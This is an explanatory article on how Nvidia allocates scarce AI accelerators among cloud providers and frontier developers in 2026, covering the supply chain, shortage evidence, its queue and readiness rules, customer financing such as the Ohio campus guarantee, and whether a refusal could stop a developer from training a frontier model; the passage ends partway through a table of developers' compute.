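# AI chip allocation as private control over who can build frontier AI

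## Why a chip seller's choices could matter for AI

AI chip allocation is a chip company's decision about which customers get how many chips, and when, while orders exceed supply. The choices of Nvidia, an American company, matter most. It designs accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models run on. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own kind, called TPUs. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, need these chips in very large numbers. If one seller supplies most of them and cannot fill every order, its commercial decisions may help determine who can build the most capable systems. How far that influence extends, and who the company answers to for it, are open questions in AI governance.

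### Why training takes so many chips

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform, each a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a run needs 10^26 FLOP and one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. A hundred thousand such chips, dividing the work perfectly, would finish in about 29 days. In practice, chips divide the work well only over very fast connections, because each chip repeatedly needs results from the others. A developer therefore cannot easily carry out a large run on small lots of chips in many places.

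The computation needed for frontier AI also keeps growing. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, showing that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Faster chips explain only part of this growth. In Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models trained since 2018, the number of chips per cluster grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of runs 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Together these factors give growth of about 3.6 times a year, less than the fivefold rate, which covers a shorter and more recent period. At 1.7 times a year, a cluster holds nearly five times as many chips after three years. A developer that keeps its present chips but receives no more will fall behind competitors that keep adding them.

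### How chips reach a developer

Nvidia designs its chips and relies on other firms to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the silicon wafers, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply memory. Other firms provide the substrates on which the components sit, encase the finished chips and test them. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026) lists several that Nvidia has enlisted to raise output, including Ibiden for substrates, Amkor for packaging and KYEC for testing. A delay at any of these firms limits how much Nvidia can sell.

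Server makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro then build the chips into complete machines. Most of these machines go to cloud providers, which own accelerators and rent them out. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from a category that combines AI clouds with industrial firms and other enterprises. The AI clouds include neoclouds, newer providers whose main business is renting out accelerators.

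Developers are at the end of this chain, and they often rent their computing capacity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to use a data-centre campus in Ohio under 20-year leases, and Anthropic rents capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX. In such cases Nvidia decides which landlords to supply and the landlords choose their tenants, so a developer that never places an order with Nvidia can still depend on how Nvidia fills other companies' orders. Nvidia sometimes has a more direct part in a developer's access to computing, as in Ohio, where it has pledged up to $105 billion in credit support for the campus OpenAI is to use.

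Nvidia's share of the world's AI chip supply depends on what one counts. Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often do not publish unit sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It converts the results into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. On that measure, Nvidia's total grew from 0.32 million in early 2023 to 18.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures reproduced in Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*. In March 2026, Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* put Nvidia's share of total AI computing capacity above 60%, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest.

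The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, attributes 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026 to Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra families, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's full share was higher because it also includes older chips. Epoch AI calculates that the Blackwell families provide about 73% of the potential capacity for running AI agents, but in a check with one AI model, a current Nvidia system delivered roughly half the predicted throughput. A share somewhat above half is large but well short of a monopoly. Google and Amazon, which own the largest alternatives, are also cloud providers, and Google trains frontier models.

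### What a shortage leaves to the seller

In the textbook case, a shortage raises the price until some buyers drop out and the remaining orders match what the seller can deliver. The chips go to whoever will pay most. Suppose instead that a seller has 100 chips, customers want 150 at the current price, and the seller doesn't change the price. A third of the demand must wait or go unmet, and price no longer determines whose. The seller can fill orders as they arrive, cut each one by a third, or put some customers ahead of others. Even first come, first served is a choice, since the seller adopted the rule and can depart from it.

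Nvidia's pricing in 2026 fits this picture in part. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in November that the company had honoured existing purchase orders at the agreed prices although its own costs had risen. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% as a result, and planned new prices for the following fiscal year. Nvidia's prices moved more slowly than others further down the chain, which is what matters for allocation, even though margins of that size don't suggest low prices.

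Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that server makers asked some customers at delivery for 25–30% more than the contract price, and in some cases 45% more, and that buyers kept accepting. Between January and late October, the rental price of Nvidia's H200 rose 160% and that of the newer B200 rose 120%, according to market data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. When rents rise while the price of an existing order stays fixed, the customer who gets the chips keeps the difference, so a place in the order book is itself worth money.

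In Berlin, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, described rationing to about six chief executives of large chip buyers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia negociaba financiación multimillonaria para clientes que no podían pagar sus chips* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. He told them about a soup seller in Japan who had a long line of customers and refused him a second bowl because there would not be enough for everyone. Huang said such a seller does not use up his stock on one or two customers and keeps his prices high. His story can illustrate both fairness to people at the back of the line and the protection of a price.

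### Supply in late 2026

The public case for a shortage dates from Nvidia's earnings call in late August, when Kress said that customers' forecasts implied growth would double in the next fiscal year. The company expected revenue to rise by only about 70% because its suppliers could not deliver more. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, took this to mean that revenue could double if supply allowed, and put the gap at roughly $100 billion. The calculation starts from analysts' estimate of $411 billion in revenue for the current fiscal year. Doubling that gives $822 billion, while a 70% rise gives about $699 billion, a difference of about $123 billion.

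The estimate rests on customers' forecasts, and buyers who expect only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But there was also physical evidence of a shortage. Memory was the scarcest input, and sellers of Nvidia systems told Martin that waits were eight months to a year. One maker, Supermicro, could ship certain models within weeks because it had built up stock at its own risk.

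On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, and the company raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

But less than two weeks later, on 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their server stocks, according to NOWnews' summary of the report, *AI算力市場變天？*. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

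The 30–40% drop is the largest of these figures and the least certain, because it comes from one unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. A named executive, Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI, reported new three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average. Price indices moved less. On-demand rents for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The B300, a more recent chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*; a year earlier it had cost $4.55. November's decline reversed a small part of a steep rise.

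The August and November reports mostly do not conflict, because they measure different things. Nvidia's forecast covers new systems over a fiscal year that begins in early 2027. The rental figures cover machines already in place, over a few weeks. That market also had a local shock when a US export rule in November cut Asian data centres off from expected Chinese tenants, and their owners tried to rent the capacity to American customers.

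Lack of financing explains more of the gap. A neocloud must buy chips and prepare a building before it collects any rent, so it may want chips but be unable to complete its order without a loan. On 22 October, Huang described neocloud demand as extremely high and capital as scarce, in an interview reported by UDN's *需求爆表 黃仁勳：AI產業資金短缺但籌資挑戰大*. Nvidia had signed a memorandum with large investment firms to raise $500 billion for its customers, but by mid-November the arrangement had produced no deals. Lenders wanted Nvidia to guarantee more than the 25% of a project's cost that it had offered, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. A forecast that assumes customers can get enough credit can therefore exceed what they are able to buy.

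Rental prices may also move differently for small and large clusters. SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). He rents out such clusters, so he gains if people believe him. If he is right, supply loosened first for small groups of chips, which matter least to frontier developers.

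In August, Nvidia told investors it needed far more supply. That same month, Huang reportedly told his finance team that the big cloud companies were turning to other chips, and that the wafers and memory Nvidia had agreed to buy were arriving like "an avalanche". Nvidia's purchase commitments had indeed grown from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true if Huang feared a surplus in later years while deliveries were still short. The account of the meeting is second-hand, and the published version includes no comment on it from Nvidia.

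Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, goes further, repeating speculation that Nvidia kept chips scarce to hold up their price. He also cites critic Ed Zitron's claim that about half of the chips Nvidia sold sit in warehouses. Neither claim is established. The reported meeting shows that Nvidia was anxious to find buyers, which suggests it would rather lend its customers money than lower its prices, more than it suggests a plan to withhold stock.

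The shortage may not last. Two investors told Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* that this was why they had turned down startups that trade computing capacity. If the shortage ended, Nvidia would have less power to choose among its customers, since a seller with unsold stock has little reason to keep a paying customer waiting.

### Private governance and accountability

A company that decides who gets a scarce input may be doing something close to governing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defines governing as setting rules for how systems and resources should be used, enforcing those rules, resolving disputes and ensuring accountability. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers that volunteer, who would in return gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In a wider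 sense, private governance is any rule or decision by a non-state body that settles what others may do in a matter of public concern. It needs no government authorisation, and a company can engage in it without meaning to.

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and attach consequences. Organ transplantation in the United States shows that a private body can allocate a scarce good and still be accountable. For decades from 1986, the United Network for Organ Sharing, a private non-profit organisation, ran the national transplant network under a federal contract, and its committees wrote the rules that ranked patients for donated organs. The rules were public, the federal health department could review them and require changes, and the government could award the contract to someone else.

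To say that Nvidia exercises unaccountable control over frontier AI is to make three claims at once:

- Nvidia has discretion. It can decide whom to serve first, and neither its contracts, the law nor a government order makes the decision for it.
- Its choices settle who can train frontier models. A developer that Nvidia passes over cannot get enough computing power from other chips, from a cloud provider or by waiting.
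- Nobody can call Nvidia to account. No court, regulator, legislature or other body can demand its reasons and impose a consequence.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If Nvidia chooses freely among customers but its choices don't affect AI developers, that is ordinary commerce, even if a disappointed customer finds the choice arbitrary. If a government decides who gets chips first, the control belongs to the state. And if a regulator can review and reverse a refusal to sell, Nvidia's power resembles that of the transplant network, which chose among patients under rules that others could change.

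## How Nvidia decides who gets chips

The fullest public account of how Nvidia chooses among its customers comes from Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026. In April that year, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia mostly serves customers in the order they buy. He described a process with a forecast, a purchase order, a check that the buyer's data centre is ready and a place in the queue. Many buyers must then wait for the server maker to decide when to ship.

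Huang had an interest in making the process sound fair. The blogger thezvi warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was promoting his own business and had proved an unreliable narrator. There is little outside evidence on most of the steps, so much of what follows is either Nvidia's account or inference from it.

### From forecast to delivery

Because chips and data centres take a long time to build, Nvidia asks customers to forecast their needs, compares the forecasts with what its suppliers can make, and decides how much production to book. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by late October 2026, including $203 billion for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. A customer missing from the forecasts when Nvidia booked that production probably has to wait for spare output or another customer's cancellation,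 although Huang did not say so.

Large cloud providers seem to learn their share early. Huang said on an earnings call in February 2024 that they knew the timing of new products, the quantities "and of course allocation" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He also said "We allocate fairly", and that Nvidia tried to avoid allocating chips unnecessarily, but he gave no measure of fairness in either remark. According to Robison, Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure customers, because those who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or look at other companies' chips. A buyer who is unhappy with its share can submit a bigger forecast or argue for more chips, but it has no public record of other customers' shares to support its argument.

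Nvidia can also move expected supply from one customer to another. Kress said in August 2026 that AI labs would bring in about a quarter of the next year's business. She called the company's platform "fungible and durable", meaning Nvidia could use it for other business if a partner changed its plans (Fortune, 2026).

A customer that has only given Nvidia a forecast has no place in the queue until it sends a purchase order. Huang said that without an order, no amount of talking makes a difference. He also said that Nvidia never gives chips to the highest bidder. It quotes a price and keeps to it even if demand rises, because he wanted customers to be able to depend on the company. By Huang's account, then, a buyer at the back of the queue cannot pay Nvidia to move forward, but it can rent from a cloud provider that already has chips, at whatever price the rental market sets.

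Minutes after agreeing that GPUs were in short supply, Huang said that a customer could order anything from a single graphics card to $100 billion of equipment with "no problem". Both statements can be true only if Nvidia can accept an order without filling it soon. Huang did not say whether Nvidia accepts every order.

**Readiness.** If a customer's data centre is unfinished, or lacks parts it needs to run, Nvidia "might decide to serve another customer first". Huang's reason was that this keeps Nvidia's own output moving. The exception is sensible, since chips delivered to an unfinished building do no work. It can also change the result a great deal. Suppose Nvidia can ship 60,000 chips in a quarter and has three orders:

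| Customer | Ordered | Chips wanted | Building ready? | Strict order of purchase | With the readiness exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50,000 | No | 50,000 | 0 |
| B | February | 40,000 | Yes | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| C | March | 30,000 | Yes | 0 | 20,000 |

Customer A ordered first but gets nothing because its building isn't finished, while Customer C ordered last and gets two-thirds of what it wanted. Nvidia decides whether a customer is ready. Huang did not explain what proof of readiness Nvidia asks for, or whether A returns to the front of the queue once its building is finished. A buyer like A can lease finished space elsewhere, if it can find any, or bring in a partner that already has a powered site.

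**Queue.** Nvidia then serves the customers who are ready in the order they bought, which Huang calls "first in, first out." If one customer orders two years of output on Monday, a customer who orders on Tuesday would wait two years in a strict queue. Nvidia must therefore have some way of dividing large orders over time, but Huang did not describe it. The soup seller in his Berlin story limited each customer's portion instead, and a company that does this has to decide how much is enough for each buyer.

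Huang's remarks about Microsoft also fit poorly with a simple queue. PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'* reports that, at an investor conference in March 2026, he said the answer was "no problem" when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for help with a few gigawatts of capacity. Huang was boasting about the memory, wafers and packaging that Nvidia had secured, and he may have left out the forecast and the purchase order for brevity. Still, in his telling, Nadella asked him directly and he agreed at once.

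Buyers who go through a server maker depend on that firm's stock and priorities as well as Nvidia's. Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at the reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that Dell or MSI might quote 12 to 16 weeks for a system while Supermicro offered to ship in about two. A buyer refused at this release stage has the most options, because it can try another server maker. Rudometkin's comparison covers only certain models, though, and a buyer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips is unlikely to find them in a reseller's stock.

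None of these steps, as Huang described them, includes an appeal. A disappointed customer can complain, wait, rent or buy another company's chips. Whether it also has a legal remedy depends on competition law.

### Huang's role and the partner programme

The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang had always kept a close eye on how Nvidia divided its chips among cloud customers. In July 2025, a podcast host asked him how he handled requests from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Huang replied "Just call me" and dismissed concerns about favouritism, according to Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips*.

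Huang told Patel that he had dinner with Musk and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, but he denied the well-known story that they begged him for GPUs there. He said they only had to place an order.

In September 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Goldman Sachs conference that delivery was "really emotional" for customers because it affected their revenue and their ability to compete, and that the emotion would go away if Nvidia could meet everyone's needs. Fortune, which reported the remarks, noted that four data-centre customers had provided nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in the previous quarter. Earlier that year Huang had personally delivered the first server with the new H200 chip to OpenAI. The delivery is evidence of a close relationship but weak evidence of who received chips in bulk, because one server makes no difference to a frontier training run.

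The best evidence that the queue for chips limits buyers comes from inside Nvidia. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, said in April 2026 that his teams wanted more GPUs and that finding them had become one of his main jobs. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Huang would tell him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Nvidia evidently puts paying customers ahead of its own researchers. A company interested only in sales would do the same, so this is little evidence of whether Nvidia treats its customers fairly relative to one another. Catanzaro added that his team's Nemotron models had gained more resources as colleagues came to see their importance, so strategic value did affect who got computing power within the company.

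Partner status may be an exception to the queue. Nvidia names some cloud companies official cloud partners. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) calls the status "coveted" and says it brings priority access to chips, in a passage about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner that US authorities have investigated. Huang did not mention this priority in his April account. If the report is right, Nvidia makes an important choice when it selects its partners, before any order arrives. A rejected applicant could still order, but from further back in the queue. The evidence is a single description in a news story that doesn't give the programme's terms, and priority could mean anything from early notice of new products to a reserved share of output.

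Kress became interim chief executive when Huang left on 12 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that she said on the results call five days later that Nvidia's commitment to its customers would not change. Customers who used to ask Huang for an exception or bring him a complaint now depend on Kress, and will later depend on a successor, for decisions that he never set out in full.

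### Money as a second way of choosing

Some customers need outside financing to buy chips when their turn in the queue comes, and Nvidia helps some of them get it. Over three years it pledged more than $70 billion in investment to startups and offered $300 billion in financial support to customers, according to Mint's *Nvidia is the central bank of AI*. This support lets Nvidia influence who receives chips without changing anyone's place in the queue.

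In the simplest form, Nvidia buys shares in an AI company, which then has more cash to spend on computing. When Nvidia announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, analysts at NewStreet Research estimated that every $10 billion invested would lead to $35 billion of spending on Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia is Backstopping America's AI Boom* describes the effect as a discount for OpenAI. The size of the discount depends on what happens to the shares. If they became worthless, Nvidia would have received a net $25 billion for $35 billion of chips, a discount of about 29%. If they kept their value, there would be no discount. Huang's promise of a steady price therefore applies to the quoted price, but the real cost of chips can be lower for a customer that Nvidia has invested in.

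Guarantees work through lenders. Seligson and Barbuscia, in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops*, explain the usual arrangement:

1. Investors set up a separate company whose only business is to own the chips.
2. That company borrows money, buys the chips and provides them to an AI firm under a long contract.
3. The AI firm's payments cover the debt.
4. If the payments stop, the company leases the chips to someone else or sells them.
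5. If the proceeds don't cover the remaining debt, the guarantor pays the difference.

The lender can rely partly on the guarantor's credit, so it may lend to a customer it would otherwise refuse, or charge that customer less. The same structure can work without a vendor's guarantee. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes an October 2025 financing plan for xAI, Musk's AI company, in which a separate company would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, with Nvidia contributing equity.

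Nvidia can also promise to rent machines from a neocloud, which has trouble borrowing if it cannot show that anyone will use them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* reports that Nvidia agreed to rent machines from two young cloud companies in Australia if they cannot find other customers. In return, it receives part of their revenue above an agreed level. The promise lets the companies borrow the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia described the arrangement as a new business model, which suggests that more such deals will follow.

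The main reported terms are as follows. Those for xAI and Lambda date from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Customer | Form of support | Reported amount or terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shares; guarantee of data-centre leases | Up to $30 billion invested; guarantee of up to $105 billion | Dwarkesh Podcast; Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Shares | $10 billion | Dwarkesh Podcast |
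| xAI | Shares, as part of a $20 billion financing for chips | $2 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| CoreWeave | Shares; agreement to buy unsold capacity | $2 billion invested; capacity deal of $6.3 billion | Dwarkesh Podcast; Hindustan Times |
| Lambda | Nvidia rents servers back from the company | $1.5 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Two Australian clouds | Nvidia rents capacity if nobody else does | Nvidia shares revenue above an agreed level | Hindustan Times |

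Patel presented the OpenAI and Anthropic figures to Huang as press reports. Huang did not dispute them, and he mentioned an investment in OpenAI on a "$30 billion scale". He also said that two more neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale, would not be where they are without Nvidia's support, but he did not give the terms.

Huang said that Nvidia does not pick winners among AI developers, and that when he invests in one he invests in all of them. The amounts in the table vary widely. They need not be equal, since the companies differ in size and in what they asked for, but a developer can buy much more with $30 billion than with $2 billion. Nvidia also cannot invest in every company that might one day train a frontier model, so it has to decide which companies count as candidates.

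Huang's account of Nvidia's history with Anthropic suggests that a developer's choice of chips may depend on who funded it. He said that Anthropic needed billions of dollars from a supplier in its early years and that Nvidia was not in a position to provide them. Google and Amazon provided the money, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Huang called Nvidia's failure to invest his mistake and said he would not repeat it. Nvidia's competitors also offer financial support. Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own AI chips, provides a guarantee for chips that Anthropic uses, according to Seligson and Barbuscia.

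Nvidia's November results also included an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). Nvidia said the purchase was meant to make AI more open and accessible. It would give Nvidia ownership of an important distribution channel for models, including models that run on its competitors' chips, but it does not change any customer's place in the queue for Nvidia's chips.

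### One deal from investment to chips

The data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows how Nvidia's financial support leads to the use of its chips. The project involves Nvidia, OpenAI and SB Energy, a developer whose investors include OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank.

On 17 August 2026, Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), an analysis of the companies' filings. SB Energy is to build nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and lease them to an OpenAI affiliate. Nvidia agreed the same day to provide up to $105 billion in credit support, which guarantees a minimum value for the leases.

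The guarantee matters because of OpenAI's credit. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025, projects closely linked to AI startups paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6–9% for those backed by companies such as Microsoft. On $10 billion of debt, the difference between 15% and 9% is $600 million a year. The rates for the Ohio campus may be quite different, but the potential savings explain why a developer would want Nvidia to guarantee the lease.

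In return, OpenAI will fill the 4.25 gigawatts with Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, according to Nvidia's filing (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). *THE CONTINUITY STACK* (Perera, 2026) describes Nvidia as the site's exclusive provider of AI computing. The site is therefore committed to Nvidia before it is ready to receive chips, since its first capacity is due in 2028. Under the process Huang described, somebody must still forecast the need and place the purchase orders.

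If OpenAI fails to make required payments, whether because of insolvency or for another reason, Nvidia does not immediately owe the full amount. The lease allows time for notices and for the tenant to fix the default. Nvidia can then check the claim and choose to take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, or start a sale. If the guaranteed value of one lease were $10 billion and a new tenant or buyer brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse any such payment, but may be unable to if it is insolvent. By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees. The Ohio guarantees take effect only as each building is finished, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in the fiscal year that begins on 31 January 2028.

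Two terms give Nvidia influence over who gets computing power. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia can take over the lease, which would let it influence who uses the site next. Nvidia also has sole discretion over whether to support a further 3.8 gigawatts at the campus. OpenAI therefore has a reason to maintain a good relationship with Nvidia long after signing the first leases.

The deal also affects the readiness check. A customer can lose its turn if its data centre is unfinished, and under this deal Nvidia is helping to pay for the data centre. Nvidia can therefore influence which customers pass the check even if it applies the same rule to every order.

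### What the $530 billion contains

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a much larger number in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The article attributes the growth mainly to purchases of memory, though its title gives the impression that Nvidia had promised this sum on behalf of its customers.

Nvidia's accounts for 25 October show a similar total of $518 billion in commitments. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, $390 billion of this, about three-quarters, was committed to suppliers, and another $102 billion was for cloud services and data-centre leases. Most of the remaining $26 billion appears to be planned investment, since Perera finds $23 billion of investment commitments in the same table, mostly for shares in other companies.

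Only part of this supports customers. Nvidia has promised the $390 billion to the firms that make its chips and memory. The $102 billion may include capacity that Nvidia rents from cloud companies that buy its chips, as it does from Lambda, but the total does not show how much. The $105 billion Ohio guarantee does not seem to be part of the $518 billion, because nothing in that sum except the supplier commitments is large enough to include it.

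Totals for Nvidia's support of its customers also need careful reading. Hindustan Times' August figure of about $230 billion adds the Ohio cap to as much as $125 billion for the plan with large investment firms. The $125 billion is a maximum, and the plan still had no deals three months later.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers still affect allocation indirectly. The more of the world's memory and packaging it reserves, the less is left for other chip designers, so a customer that Nvidia turns away may find those designers short of supply too. Huang said in March that scarcity was "fantastic for us", partly because Nvidia had already secured what it needed.

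### Many customers, or dependent ones

People who follow Nvidia disagree about why it funds neoclouds. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, believes that Huang wants a "multipolar world" in which no small group of companies controls AI computing, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. A less generous view is that Nvidia's largest customers are becoming competitors, so it supports companies that depend on it. Mint notes that most hyperscalers now design their own chips, at a fifth to a third of the cost of Nvidia's.

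Huang accepted part of the first view, saying that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. But when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nvidia gave chips to CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to keep the market divided, Huang told him the premise was wrong. Both answers can be true if Nvidia gives neoclouds no priority in the queue for chips but favours them financially.

Sales have shifted in the direction that both views predict. Tom's Hardware's growth rates imply that customers other than hyperscalers accounted for about 31% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the autumn of 2025 and 44% a year later. The shift may also reflect demand from governments and ordinary companies, which are also counted as non-hyperscalers. Nvidia has not deprived the hyperscalers of chips, and the shift paused in the latest quarter, when sales to them grew by 23% and sales to everyone else by 18%.

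Some evidence suggests that Nvidia does not always favour loyal customers. It invested in OpenAI, which has a large deal with AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, and is developing its own chip. It also invested in Anthropic, which runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. According to Ekonomist, when Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems went into service, the clouds that had them included Microsoft and Google, which make competing chips, as well as CoreWeave and Nebius, which Nvidia supports. Some customers have alleged that Nvidia punishes those who buy from rivals, which is a matter for the law on dominant sellers.

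The financing terms are better evidence for the less generous view. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee comes with a commitment to Nvidia's systems. The Australian arrangement makes sense for Nvidia only if the companies spend the borrowed money on its chips, and Nvidia then takes a share of what those chips earn. A neocloud with no chip design of its own and a loan backed by Nvidia would find it hard to change supplier.

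Nvidia most likely spreads its supply because it wants many customers and wants most of them to need its chips. Spreading supply reduces the hyperscalers' bargaining power, and neoclouds help with this because they have little alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia can act on this ordinary commercial motive without making exceptions to its own queue. To find out whether it makes them anyway, an outsider would need to know when customers ordered their chips, became ready for them and received them, and why Nvidia made each exception.

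## Whether a refusal can stop a developer from training a frontier model

If Nvidia refused to sell chips to a particular AI developer, the developer could look for computing power elsewhere. What it can train depends on the total it gets from all of these sources:

- Nvidia chips that it buys, directly or through a server maker
- Nvidia chips that it rents from a cloud provider
- Google's TPUs
- Trainium, the accelerator that Amazon designs
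- GPUs from AMD
- chips that it already owns or has under lease.

A refusal by Nvidia can stop a developer from training a frontier model only if the developer cannot get enough computing power from other sources before the model would be outdated. If it can, Nvidia can still delay the training run, make it more expensive, or obtain terms that the developer would otherwise reject. How long the developer can wait depends on its competitors, because a model that would have led the field one year may be ordinary the next.

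### What fewer chips do to a training run

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Large runs achieve only part of that peak, assumed here to be 40%.

1. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
2. The run needs 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days.
3. With 145,000 chips, the run takes 100 days.
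4. With half as many chips, it takes 200 days.

The developer with half the chips still finishes training, but 100 days late. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so the frontier would move about 4 points during the delay. Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so the delay is about half that gap.

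The result depends heavily on how many of the refused chips the developer can replace, and on how many it wanted from Nvidia in the first place:

| Share of refused chips replaced | Length of run if all chips were to come from Nvidia | Length of run if half were to come from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 days | 100 days |
| Three-quarters | 133 days | 114 days |
| Half | 200 days | 133 days |
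| A quarter | 400 days | 160 days |
| None | No run | 200 days |

A developer that planned to use only Nvidia chips and replaces a quarter of them finishes 300 days late. If the computation used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will by then be nearly four times the size of the developer's. The developer would have a new model but probably not a frontier model, so the refusal would have much the same effect as a veto.

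The table treats all chips as interchangeable, which makes replacement look easier than it is. A developer must adapt its software to train on another company's chips, and it is hard to combine different kinds of chip in one run. The replacements also can't be spread across many providers, because a large run needs fast connections between chips. But a developer can reduce the number of chips it needs by planning a smaller run or finding a method that gets the same result from less computation.

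### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the largest developers were using in December 2025. The last column below, calculated from these estimates, gives the share of each developer's computing power that the example run would occupy for 100 days.

| Developer | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Main sources | Share the run would occupy |
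|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Nvidia chips rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own fleet, largely TPUs | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, rented mainly from Amazon and Google | 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | GPUs that Meta owns, plus rented capacity | 15% |
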